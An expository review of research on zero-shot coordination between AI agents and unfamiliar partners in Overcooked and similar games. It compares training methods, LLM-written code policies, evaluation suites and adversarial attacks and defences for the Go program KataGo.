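Building a population takes much more computing time than self-play. In *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023) report that Maximum Entropy Population training can take over 15 hours on one graphics card for a single kitchen, compared with under an hour for self-play. They propose a faster method, E3T, with only one training partner. At each step, the partner takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise acts like a copy of the cooperator. The cooperator also learns to predict its partner's next action from the previous five steps.

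| Method | Training time for one kitchen, in hours | Average return with human proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 | 65.8 |
| Population-based training | 2.7 | 66.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.6 | 71.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 17.9 | 89.7 |
| E3T | 1.9 | 114.1 |

E3T scored higher than the best population method in about a ninth of the training time. Its training partner has no strategy that the cooperator lacks, but the partner's random moves lead the pair into states that ordinary self-play would miss. This fits the evidence that unfamiliar states cause much of the failure in the standard kitchens. Populations may still be needed, because a partner that sometimes moves at random is unlikely to show a consistent preference, such as favoring tomatoes throughout a game.

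Predicting the partner's actions also accounts for some of the gain. When Yan and colleagues tested the two parts separately with other trained agents, prediction improved on self-play in all five kitchens, and random actions improved on self-play in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. In that kitchen, too many random moves stop the pair from earning any reward to learn from.

Too much randomness also hurt in Coordination Ring, where returns rose and then fell as ε increased. The best value was 0.3 with other trained agents and 0.5 with the human proxy, so even within one kitchen, the right amount of variety depended on the cooperator's eventual partner. The researchers set ε to zero for Forced Coordination.

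## Experiments with varied tasks, adaptation during play and policies written as code

E3T's results suggest that an agent can become more robust with only one training partner, as long as something takes the pair into unusual states. Changing the task can also do this, without a population of partners. Some researchers have trained agents across many tasks, while others have built agents that work out a stranger's strategy during the game. Both approaches challenge the view that robustness comes mainly from training with the range of partners an agent will meet.

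### Self-play across many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single agent by self-play in a vast range of Overcooked kitchens. The objective of their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, averages over kitchens instead of partners:

J(c) = Σ P(m) × S(c, c, m)

Here P(m) is the probability of drawing kitchen m, and S(c, c, m) is the expected return when agent c plays there with a copy of itself. A program generates the kitchens as follows:

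1. Take the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and remove everything else.
2. Put pots, onions, plates and serving counters in random places, with at least one of each where a cook can reach it.
3. Choose random starting positions for the cooks, and turn about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees.

The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchen layouts. Training lasted 3 billion steps, so even if the layout had changed at every step, the agent would have seen fewer than one in ten million of the possible layouts.

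An agent that always trains in the same kitchen can learn a fixed sequence of moves, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking something up. In Counter Circuit, one of Jha and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents had learned to circle clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled to work together. Such habits help little when the pots and onions are in different places. An agent that trains across many kitchens has to base its actions on the objects around it and on what its partner is doing.

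Maps of where the agents walked fit this explanation. In Counter Circuit, ordinary self-play agents kept to a fixed route and seemed to visit at most one pot. The agent trained across kitchens moved around more evenly and spent most of its time near the pots, onions, plates and serving counter. But the maps do not show whether this agent cooperated better because it had fewer arbitrary habits or because it had practised in more states, since changing the kitchen has both effects.

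### A small game with two goals

Jha and colleagues also tested the idea in a simpler game. Two players start on opposite sides of a small grid and have to stand on different green squares. They lose 1 point for each step and gain 3 points for every step they spend on the two squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players, so the pair has to settle who goes to which.

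The researchers trained one agent with random starting positions and goals, but left out the fixed layout they would use for testing. With partners from other training runs, it scored 0.931 in that layout. Ordinary self-play agents and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored lower, although they had trained in the test layout. An ideal player would score 0.955, or 191 of a possible 200 points, because it spends three of the 100 steps walking.

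Adding a second pair of goals made the game much harder. Players could now score by standing on either the two green squares or two pink ones, which gave them four equally good ways to coordinate. In the fixed layout, the agent trained on varied layouts scored 0.404, compared with 0.251 for a population method and 0.083 for ordinary self-play. Training with the squares in different places teaches an agent to find them, but two strangers may still choose different colours when both pairs are equally close.

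### Results in Overcooked

In the five standard Overcooked kitchens, agents trained across generated kitchens averaged 130.5 in cross-play, more than agents trained in those five kitchens with ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T. In 100 newly generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero.

Those zeros show that training in one kitchen does not prepare an agent for another, but they are little evidence of how well it works with new partners. The standard kitchens were also more familiar to Jha and colleagues' agents than they might seem, because the generator used the same walls and rejected a kitchen only if its objects were in the same places as in a test kitchen.

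Another 100 million steps of self-play in one standard kitchen raised the agent's cross-play score there but lowered its scores in the 100 new kitchens. When the researchers first combined varied kitchens with varied partners, by adding E3T's noisy partner that acted at random half the time, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suggest that so much variety at once requires a larger network and longer training. Even without the noisy partner, the agent was still improving after 3 billion steps.

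### Virtual variants of one kitchen

Kang and colleagues create variety without changing the kitchen. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, trains partners to avoid particular states. A partner that loses points for approaching the shortest route to the pot, for example, has to find another way to make soup. The partner's reward is

r′ = r − a × Σ 1/(d + ε)

where r is the game's reward, d is the distance between the current state and a blocked one, and a sets the strength of the penalty. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and the sum runs over all the blocked states.

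One network plays all these partners. It receives the list of blocked states as an input, so changing the list changes its behavior. The cooperator doesn't receive the list and loses no points for entering a blocked state. It plays about half its games with a copy of itself and the rest with one of these partners.

Some states are essential to the task. If the partner cannot go near the plates, it cannot serve soup, and the cooperator learns little from playing with it. The method therefore estimates how much return the partners lose when a state is blocked, and gradually makes states with larger losses less likely to be blocked. By the end of training, the probability of blocking a state is proportional to e^(−loss), so a state whose loss is 3 points higher than another's is about a twentieth as likely to be blocked.

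The largest gain came in a game where four players start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal, so there are 24 ways to assign players to goals. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with their own training partners and 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score to 236, and State-Blocked Coordination raised it to 957.

The method also had the highest cross-play returns in Overcooked:

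| Kitchen | Plain self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

These results conflict with those of Jha and colleagues. When Kang and colleagues ran Cross-Environment Cooperation, it did worse than Fictitious Co-Play in three of the four kitchens, although it trained for 100 times as many steps as their other self-play agents. Yu and colleagues had already shown that careful training can greatly improve Fictitious Co-Play, so the ranking may depend on how well each group trained its baselines. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method separately for each kitchen, while the settings they list for the older methods are the same for every kitchen.

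State-Blocked Coordination is both an alternative to varied partners and a way of producing them. In Counter Circuit, removing the partners with blocked states lowered the cross-play return from 168 to 38, the same as E3T's. This is expected, because the method also uses E3T's random moves and its prediction of the partner's next action. Choosing the blocked states at random, without regard to how much blocking them would hurt the partner's performance, lowered the return from 168 to 119, so variety helped more when the partners could still do the task.

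### Self-play in traffic

Driving also depends on conventions, such as who goes first at a junction. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation. A single network drove all the vehicles, but the researchers randomised how each vehicle handled and how much its reward depended on goals such as comfort and avoiding collisions. The policy outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, some of which used recordings of real traffic, without having trained on any human driving.

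Copies of one network with different rewards are, in effect, different partners, much like the biased partners in Hidden-Utility Self-Play. The result therefore supports large-scale self-play with varied drivers more than self-play with identical ones. Tests with recorded traffic also leave out part of the problem, because recorded drivers cannot react to the car by braking or waving it through.

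### Varying kitchens and partners together

Zhang and colleagues combined varied partners with varied kitchens more successfully than Jha and colleagues had. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains several agents by self-play across many generated kitchens. It keeps an early, a middle and a late version of each agent, so six agents supply 18 partners. It then freezes these partners and trains a cooperator with them, again across many kitchens.

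The cooperator also learns to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and the action it is about to take. Because the next state depends partly on the partner, this trains the network to keep track of what its partner is likely to do. For example, if the partner is about to put an onion in the pot, the correct prediction is that the partner's hands will be empty and the pot will have one more onion. Without this extra task, cross-play returns were clearly lower throughout training.

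In the researchers' foraging game, agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved, whether they had trained by self-play or with the varied partners of Fictitious Co-Play. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped better, but they still formed conventions. When both the partner and the positions were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play.

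In Overcooked, the combined method had the highest average cross-play return in the five standard kitchens, even though it had never trained in them and most of the other methods had. It also did best when paired with human proxies and, in a separate trial, with 73 people.

These gains did not come from partners whose actions varied more within a given kitchen. Zhang and colleagues' population was slightly more diverse than the others when measured by the difference between its two most similar members, but the populations rank differently on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which covers all members.

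| Source of partners | Average divergence across the five kitchens |
|---|---|
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 0.299 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.309 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.336 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 |

The most successful method had the least varied partners on this measure, but its cooperator trained with them in a much wider range of kitchens and also had the prediction task. Even so, the comparison shows that differences in partners' actions are a poor guide to how robust the cooperator will be.

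The cooperator also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it held an onion while the nearer pot needed two more onions and the farther pot needed one. With a well-trained partner, it usually used the nearer pot, since the partner could be expected to bring the last onion. With a less skilled partner, it more often walked to the farther pot and completed that soup itself. A simple classifier could identify from the network's internal activity whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and the classifier's accuracy improved as the game went on. The same kind of classifier did not work on the agent trained by self-play across kitchens.

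### Inferring a partner's strategy

Zhang and colleagues' cooperator learned to adapt without explicit instructions on how to do it. Other methods add a separate step that identifies the partner's strategy and selects a response. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these methods, TALENTS.

Like GAMMA, TALENTS trains a variational autoencoder to summarise how players behave in recorded games. It then uses these summaries to group similar players into clusters. One cluster might contain cooks who mostly boil rice, and another cooks who wash dishes. During training, the cooperator is given its partner's cluster and learns adjustments that make some actions more likely with that type of partner.

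With a stranger, the agent has to work out the cluster for itself. It starts by giving each of the K clusters an equal weight. After every action by the partner, it does the following:

1. Multiply each cluster's weight by p^η, where p is the probability that the cluster gave to the action and η sets how fast the agent learns.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a small fraction α of the total weight and share it equally among all the clusters.
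4. Respond as if the partner belonged to the cluster with the most weight.

The sharing step helps the agent revise its estimate of which cluster fits the partner. Suppose there are two clusters, A and B, with η = 1. The partner begins with actions that have probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, then switches to a strategy with the opposite probabilities. Without sharing, each early action multiplies the odds of A over B by four. After 100 such actions, B would need more than 100 contrary actions to overtake A. If the agent shares 5% of the weight at each step, B never falls below 2.5% and overtakes A after three contrary actions.

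Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner halfway through an episode with one that used a different strategy. A static version of TALENTS, without the sharing step, continued to identify its partner as the original one, and its reward dropped noticeably in the second half. The full version kept adjusting. People may also change strategy during a game, so identifying a partner once at the start may not be enough.

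TALENTS had the highest average return in three of four kitchens when playing with held-out partners that preferred particular jobs. The kitchens came from a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and orders that expired.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single response to the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
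| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

The exception was Forced Coordination, where the layout determines who does what. The researchers suggest that agents built to adapt to many kinds of partner may do worse when the task requires each player to stick closely to a role.

A longer paper on the method, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), gives a mathematical guarantee for the inference. It compares the agent with one that always picks the best cluster in hindsight and may switch a limited number of times. Over T steps with m different strategies, the agent's extra loss grows at most in proportion to

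√(T × m × (ln K + ln(T/m)))

The average extra loss per step therefore shrinks in a long game if the partner seldom switches. In TALENTS, however, loss measures how badly a cluster predicted the partner's actions, not how many soups the team failed to deliver. The cluster that best predicts a stranger's movements may not be the one whose response works best with them. If no cluster fits, the agent can only choose the closest, so adaptation during play still depends on the range of partners used in training.

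### Partners who adapt too

In TALENTS, the agent tries to detect its partner's strategy, but the partner may be trying to detect the agent's at the same time. Neither starts if both wait for the other to reveal a plan, and they may keep switching if both change plans in response to each other.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, prepare an agent for such partners by training in levels:

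- **Level 0.** A set of robot policies, each of which follows a fixed plan.
- **Level 1.** Simulated people, trained with the Level 0 robots. They learn to work out which robot they have and adapt to it.
- **Level 2.** The final agent, trained with the Level 1 simulated people. It learns to work with partners who adapt.

The policies at each level stay frozen while the next level trains. If the agent and the simulated people learned together, they could develop private conventions, as self-play agents do.

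This order of training explains the resulting behaviour. Level 1 partners waited to see which recipe the other cook would start, so the Level 2 agent learned to start first and give them something to follow. Agents trained with other methods often kept changing recipes when they played with adaptive partners.

The researchers tested the agents with eight unfamiliar adaptive partners in a version of Overcooked where both cooks had to contribute. In ten rounds of five episodes, the nested agent succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for the next best method, a general-purpose policy. The nested agent's lowest success rate with any partner was 60%, while the general-purpose policy failed every time with one of the eight partners.

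Biswas and colleagues tested the agent with eight simulated partners and had not yet tried it with people. A person who also likes to begin first might start a different recipe at the same time as the agent, which would rarely have happened in training if the agent's partners usually waited. Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem rules out a guarantee for every adaptive partner, so a method like this has to assume that partners adapt in a particular way. Trials are needed to test whether people do.

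### Policies written as code

Instead of training with a population of partners, Chirra and colleagues used coding agents, which are large language models with tools for writing and running programs. Each agent received a description of a game's rules and had up to two hours to write a policy as code. It could run two copies of the policy together, examine the results and revise the code. It had no access to the internet, the game's source code or programs from other runs. During the final games, the finished program chose every action without calling the language model.

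The agent saw scores only from self-play, but the researchers asked it for a policy that would work with independently written partners and warned it against private conventions. In a comparison where they asked only for a high self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The same models could therefore write specialised or cooperative policies, depending on their instructions.

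The researchers ran each model six times with differently worded instructions, then paired the resulting programs. The table shows cross-play returns in OvercookedV2, a version of the game designed so that experience of varied states is not enough to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Claude Fable 5.1 is from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra is from OpenAI.

| Layout | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
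|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 4 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 6 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | 6 | 4 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | 23 | 10 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 1 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 13 | 11 | 211 | 203 |

The population methods are a weak comparison here because their agents had barely learned to play. In the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen, the maximum entropy agent averaged only 7 in self-play. The low cross-play scores of these methods are therefore weak evidence about whether a population of competent partners would have helped. Ordinary self-play agents could play well with their training partners, so their cross-play score of −81 in the same kitchen comes from incompatible codes.

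In the Test-Time Protocol kitchens, the programs had to adapt during play. In one program by GPT-6 Astra, the cook who can see the order puts a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the other cook adds. It reuses markers that led to the right ingredient and tries another if nothing happens. If the marker changes during cooking, the other cook takes this as a sign that it chose the wrong ingredient, and can then correct its interpretation and set the unwanted dish aside. A program by Claude Fable 5.1 for the wide kitchen weighs 17 possible explanations of its partner's position and direction, including that they mean nothing. Like TALENTS, it revises its estimates as it observes more.

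Both the model's existing abilities and its practice contributed to the results. In the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen, GPT-6 Astra scored 119 in cross-play when it had to write its program in one attempt without testing, and 155 when it could test and revise. Two less capable models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored only 33 and 8 in the same kitchen.

Memory of the benchmark is unlikely to explain most of the result, although the models might have read about OvercookedV2 during training. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens. The Claude models named all six, but none of the models could reproduce a layout exactly. In one of two new kitchens that the researchers designed, plain self-play agents scored 90 with their training partners and 31 in cross-play, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 and 66.

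These programs show that an agent can cooperate with unfamiliar programs without practising with a population the researchers supplied. Experience of other players may still matter, because a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about how people work together. The researchers' logs also show Claude Fable 5.1 writing alternative partners to test whether its policy was robust, so in those cases it created some of the partner variety itself.

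### Agreement between runs and play with strangers

Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play between runs necessary for zero-shot coordination but not sufficient. The six runs of each model had no access to one another's work, but they shared the model's tendencies. If the model tends to use the left-hand counter for the first ingredient on a list, all six programs may do so, and they will coordinate with one another even if an unfamiliar partner does not understand the convention.

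Programs from different models also worked well together, and GPT-6 Astra paired with Claude Fable 5.1 generally scored highest. This is stronger evidence because different companies trained the two models. But the models probably learned from much of the same public text, so they may still share assumptions that a person or another designer's agent would not make.

Results from two-player Hanabi show that agreement between runs can be a poor guide to how well policies play with other partners. Chirra and colleagues tested policies with bots trained on human games and with a bot that follows the H-group conventions, a written system that many human players use. A game scored zero if the team lost all its lives, so serious misunderstandings could erase the points already earned.

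| Policy | With other runs of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a high entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the H-group conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's H-group program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

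The self-play agents with a high entropy bonus agreed almost perfectly across runs but did worst with both kinds of human-like bot. When paired with one another, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored about five points lower than those agents did, but they scored much higher with both kinds of bot. Selecting an agent only by agreement between runs would therefore have led to the wrong choice for either kind of bot.

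Reading the H-group conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the bot that uses them from 14.87 to 20.25. Its score with the bots trained on human games fell slightly, from 19.34 to 18.17, perhaps because many of the recorded players followed other conventions. The neural network in the last row trained by self-play but was also rewarded for choosing the same actions as GPT-6 Astra's program. It scored highest with both kinds of bot.

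None of these tests involved a live person. In one version of Yokai, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 with one another, while pairs of people in an earlier study averaged 5.7 over 25 games. Neither score measures how well a program would play with a person. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

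## Tests designed to find failures

Average return can hide rare failures and failures with a particular partner. Suppose an agent gets stuck and earns nothing in one game out of 200, which lowers its average by only 0.5%. A trial of 100 games has about a 61% chance of missing the failure, but if people play a million games with the agent, about 5,000 will go wrong. Reporting the worst-case return helps only if one of the test partners triggers the failure. PopGen's worst-case scores, for example, cover four partners per game.

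In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tested agents by having them play with people, but found that players differed so much that they would have needed huge samples to tell the agents apart. Researchers have instead looked for failures by writing difficult situations by hand, generating a wide range of test partners, and training an adversary to make the agent fail.

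### Unit tests for cooperators

Programmers use unit tests to check that a piece of software gives the right output for a particular input, often an unusual one. Knott and colleagues wrote similar tests for Overcooked. Each test puts the agent in a specific situation and checks whether it does something sensible within a time limit. The researchers kept only situations where a person could easily see what the agent should do. They wrote three kinds of test:

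- **Unusual states.** The right action is the same whoever the partner is. In one test, the partner is already holding a plate and the agent is in the best position to fetch an onion for the pot.
- **Unusual partners.** The right action depends on how the partner behaves, but the agent does not need to remember earlier events. In one test, a partner carrying soup insists on walking straight to the delivery counter, and the agent has to get out of the way.
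- **Partners recognisable only from memory.** In one test, the partner has stopped playing, as if the person had left the keyboard. The agent has to notice that its partner is not moving and deliver the soup itself.

The suite contains ten types of test, each with several starting arrangements, because a learned policy may pass when an onion is on one counter and fail when it is on another. The researchers developed the method in the original kitchens, then designed four new ones for their main experiments so that the results would not depend on the layouts used during development.

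None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planner scored 86% on unusual states, 95% on unusual partners and 75% on the memory tests. It lists the jobs that need doing, chooses one and finds a path, so it can act sensibly even when the kitchen is in a state it has never seen.

The planner's 75% on the memory tests is surprising because it has almost no memory. It uses history only to detect when it has been stuck for a while, so that it can try a random move. An agent can evidently pass many of these tests by doing whatever job is left undone, without working out that its partner has stopped. The same team designed the planner and the tests, so both may reflect the same idea of good cooking.

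The tests also revealed a weakness in the cloned models that often stand in for people. The best clones passed 21% of the tests with unusual states, while a version of the planner fitted to human play passed 81%. The clones are therefore a poor guide to what a person would do in an unusual state, such as a cluttered kitchen. Yet the two had similar average returns with a set of held-out partners, at 71.8 for the clones and 77.7 for the planner.

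### Better and more varied human models

Knott and colleagues used the tests to compare three changes to training: starting games from states in recorded human play, replacing the cloned partner with a planner that had human-like limits, and training with a population of partners instead of one. They also measured each agent's average return with 20 held-out partners, half clones and half planners.

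Varied starting states raised test scores in nearly every comparison, much as added states had improved cross-play in Gessler and colleagues' experiments. But average return stayed about the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. A designer who looked only at average return would have seen no reason to use varied starts.

Better human models helped less. An agent trained with one planner scored higher on unusual states than an agent trained with one clone, but this advantage disappeared when both trained from varied starts. On the other measures, it did about the same or worse.

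Agents trained with twenty clones did better than those trained with one, both on the tests and in average return. Agents trained with twenty planners, however, generally did no better than those trained with one, and sometimes did worse. The clones differed only in their random seeds, whereas the planners differed in how far they looked ahead, how often they paused and how readily they stepped aside. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planners were too varied for the agent to learn to work with them all, and that a larger network or longer training might help. Increasing the number of planners, up to 500, did slowly improve every measure.

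Agents trained with a mix of ten clones and ten planners scored about as well on the tests as agents trained with 20 clones, but had a higher average return. This is weak evidence for mixing, because the held-out partners were also half clones and half planners, and the whole gain came from one of the four kitchens.

These tests can only find failures that someone has thought to look for. The researchers extended their list of tests by playing with trained agents and trying to confuse them, but they note that even a perfect score would not show that an agent is robust. They also left out situations with more than one reasonable response, which are common when people cooperate.

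### Generating test partners with ZSC-Eval

Writing tests by hand takes time, and each test works only in the game it was written for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) automated part of this work in *ZSC-Eval* by generating a varied set of test partners. They argue that human proxies and self-play agents trained from new seeds are too narrow a test.

ZSC-Eval trains each candidate partner with its own reward:

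r′ = r + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here r is the game's reward, φᵢ records whether event i has just happened, and wᵢ is the weight on that event. For example, a partner with a weight of −20 on taking onions from the dispenser tends to leave that job to the other cook. Each candidate trains alongside an agent that receives the ordinary reward and serves as its approximate best response. The researchers generated up to 194 candidates for a kitchen and removed any that could not deliver a single soup with their best response.

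They then chose partners that called for different responses. For each candidate, they counted how often its best response caused each event, which gives a list of numbers θ. The similarity of two best responses is θᵢ · θⱼ, found by multiplying the matching counts and adding the results. The diversity of a group is the determinant of the table of similarities. For two best responses, this is

(θ₁ · θ₁)(θ₂ · θ₂) − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

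If one best response puts ten onions in pots and serves no soups, while another puts no onions in pots and serves ten soups, their diversity is 100 × 100 − 0² = 10,000. If the second instead puts nine onions in pots and serves one soup, the diversity falls to 100 × 82 − 90² = 100. Two identical best responses have zero diversity, even if the partners they respond to behave very differently.

The algorithm samples many groups, favouring those with larger determinants, and keeps the most diverse one. It also adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners. In Coordination Ring, partners chosen this way used the counters more than partners chosen for differences in their own behaviour.

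### Scoring against the best response

A low return may mean that the cooperator played badly or that its partner was hard to work with. ZSC-Eval therefore divides the cooperator's return with partner p by the return of p's approximate best response:

score = S(c, p) / S(BR(p), p)

Suppose the best possible return is 300 with a skilled partner and 60 with a slow one. One cooperator earns 150 and 60 with these partners, and another earns 210 and 0, so both average 105. Dividing each return by the best possible one gives the first cooperator scores of 0.5 and 1 and the second 0.7 and 0, which makes the second's complete failure with the slow partner much easier to see.

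Wang, Zhang and colleagues summarise these scores with an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. This makes the result less sensitive to outliers, but an agent could fail completely with almost a quarter of its test partners and those zeros would be left out of the average. Someone looking for failures should examine the lowest scores separately.

The choice of test partners changed which training method appeared best. The researchers compared rankings from ZSC-Eval and older tests with rankings from games played by 145 people. The table shows the rankings in Counter Circuit, where 1 is best and COLE is the method from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*.

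| Test partners | Hidden-utility | Maximum entropy | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

COLE ranked first when the test partners were self-play agents but fourth with people and with ZSC-Eval's partners. Hidden-utility training ranked fourth with self-play agents and first with the other two groups. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, ZSC-Eval ranked hidden-utility training second and Fictitious Co-Play third, but games with people reversed that order. The human proxies gave the same ranking as ZSC-Eval, so ZSC-Eval's partners were no better than the proxies at predicting the human ranking there.

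The comparison covers only five methods and two kitchens, so it is limited evidence that ZSC-Eval predicts human results. ZSC-Eval may also favour hidden-utility training, because that method creates its training partners in almost the same way as ZSC-Eval creates its test partners, by giving them random rewards for events. However, people also ranked the method first in Counter Circuit, so this similarity cannot fully explain its result there.

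In these tests, cooperators trained with more partners generally scored higher, but the improvement was clear only in kitchens with several recipes, where there were more strategies to learn. All the methods did worse with skilled test partners than with moderately skilled ones, and larger training populations helped less with the skilled ones. The researchers suggest that the training methods produce too few partners that are both skilled and different from one another.

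### Adversarial attacks on a Go program

An adversary can find failures that would not show up in a list of tests or a random sample of partners. The best-studied example is Go, a zero-sum game in which self-play should be safest. One might expect a program far stronger than any human to handle unfamiliar moves, even though self-play does not guarantee perfect minimax play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with weaker ones and moving to stronger ones. The adversary could not see KataGo's weights, but it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play like it.

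The adversary first learned to make KataGo pass too early, ending a game that KataGo was winning on the board. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked the trick with a rule about passing and trained another adversary.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo wrongly evaluated the ring as safe and often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture.

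This attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo's strength against good players did not carry over to a weak player that exploited a flaw in its play. A Go expert on the team also learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

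These results disprove the claim that competitive self-play is safe against any unfamiliar behaviour, but they do not show that it is as fragile as cooperative self-play. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Finding them took a deliberate search, although people could repeat the exploit once they knew how. By contrast, the self-play cooks in Overcooked did poorly with ordinary people who were trying to help.

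### Defences against the attack

KataGo's developers began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained adversary won 47% of games against a KataGo network from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Each defence failed against at least one newly trained attacker.

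| Version under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

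Training against attacks made KataGo harder to beat, but the win rates can't be used to rank the defences directly, because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo searched to different depths. For instance, the attacker that won 81% of games after nine rounds of defence won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions.

The "gift" attack used a different weakness, leading KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position would stop it from taking a stone back. The other attacks all relied on rings, with small changes in size, position or the stones inside. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of this research, KataGo's developer also attributes the attacks on the nine-round version and the vision transformer to the same weakness with rings.

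After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but it still failed against new variations that a person would find no harder. It had trained on many examples of the problem without learning a rule that covered new ones. Training with a population of partners may have the same limitation. An agent trained with one cook who blocks a corridor will not necessarily cope with another who blocks it from the other end.

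Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause, because an agent that meets only opponents who reason as it does has little incentive to explore other ways of playing. They propose training against a wider range of opponents, but finding those opponents takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

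A more recent network design reduced the problem but did not remove it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. In games that began with a ring already on the board, the known attacker beat an ordinary convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. The researchers used openings from only 24 published games and did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, although newly trained attackers had defeated earlier defences.

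Both of Ju and colleagues' networks learned from a million games between strong human players. The ordinary network's high loss rate suggests that a network can acquire this weakness without self-play. Strong players may seldom build such rings against each other, so training on their games could leave the same gap.

All these tests used older networks. KataGo's training site lists stronger ones released in March and April 2026, but a network that is stronger in ordinary games may still be vulnerable to these attacks.

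### What counts as a fair adversary

The same kind of search is much harder to use in a cooperative game. An adversary in Go tries to beat KataGo, as any opponent would. But an Overcooked partner trying to make the team fail can stand in front of the delivery counter, which Knott and colleagues point out guarantees a return of zero. A perfect cooperator and an agent that never moves would get the same score, so the test would reveal nothing about either.

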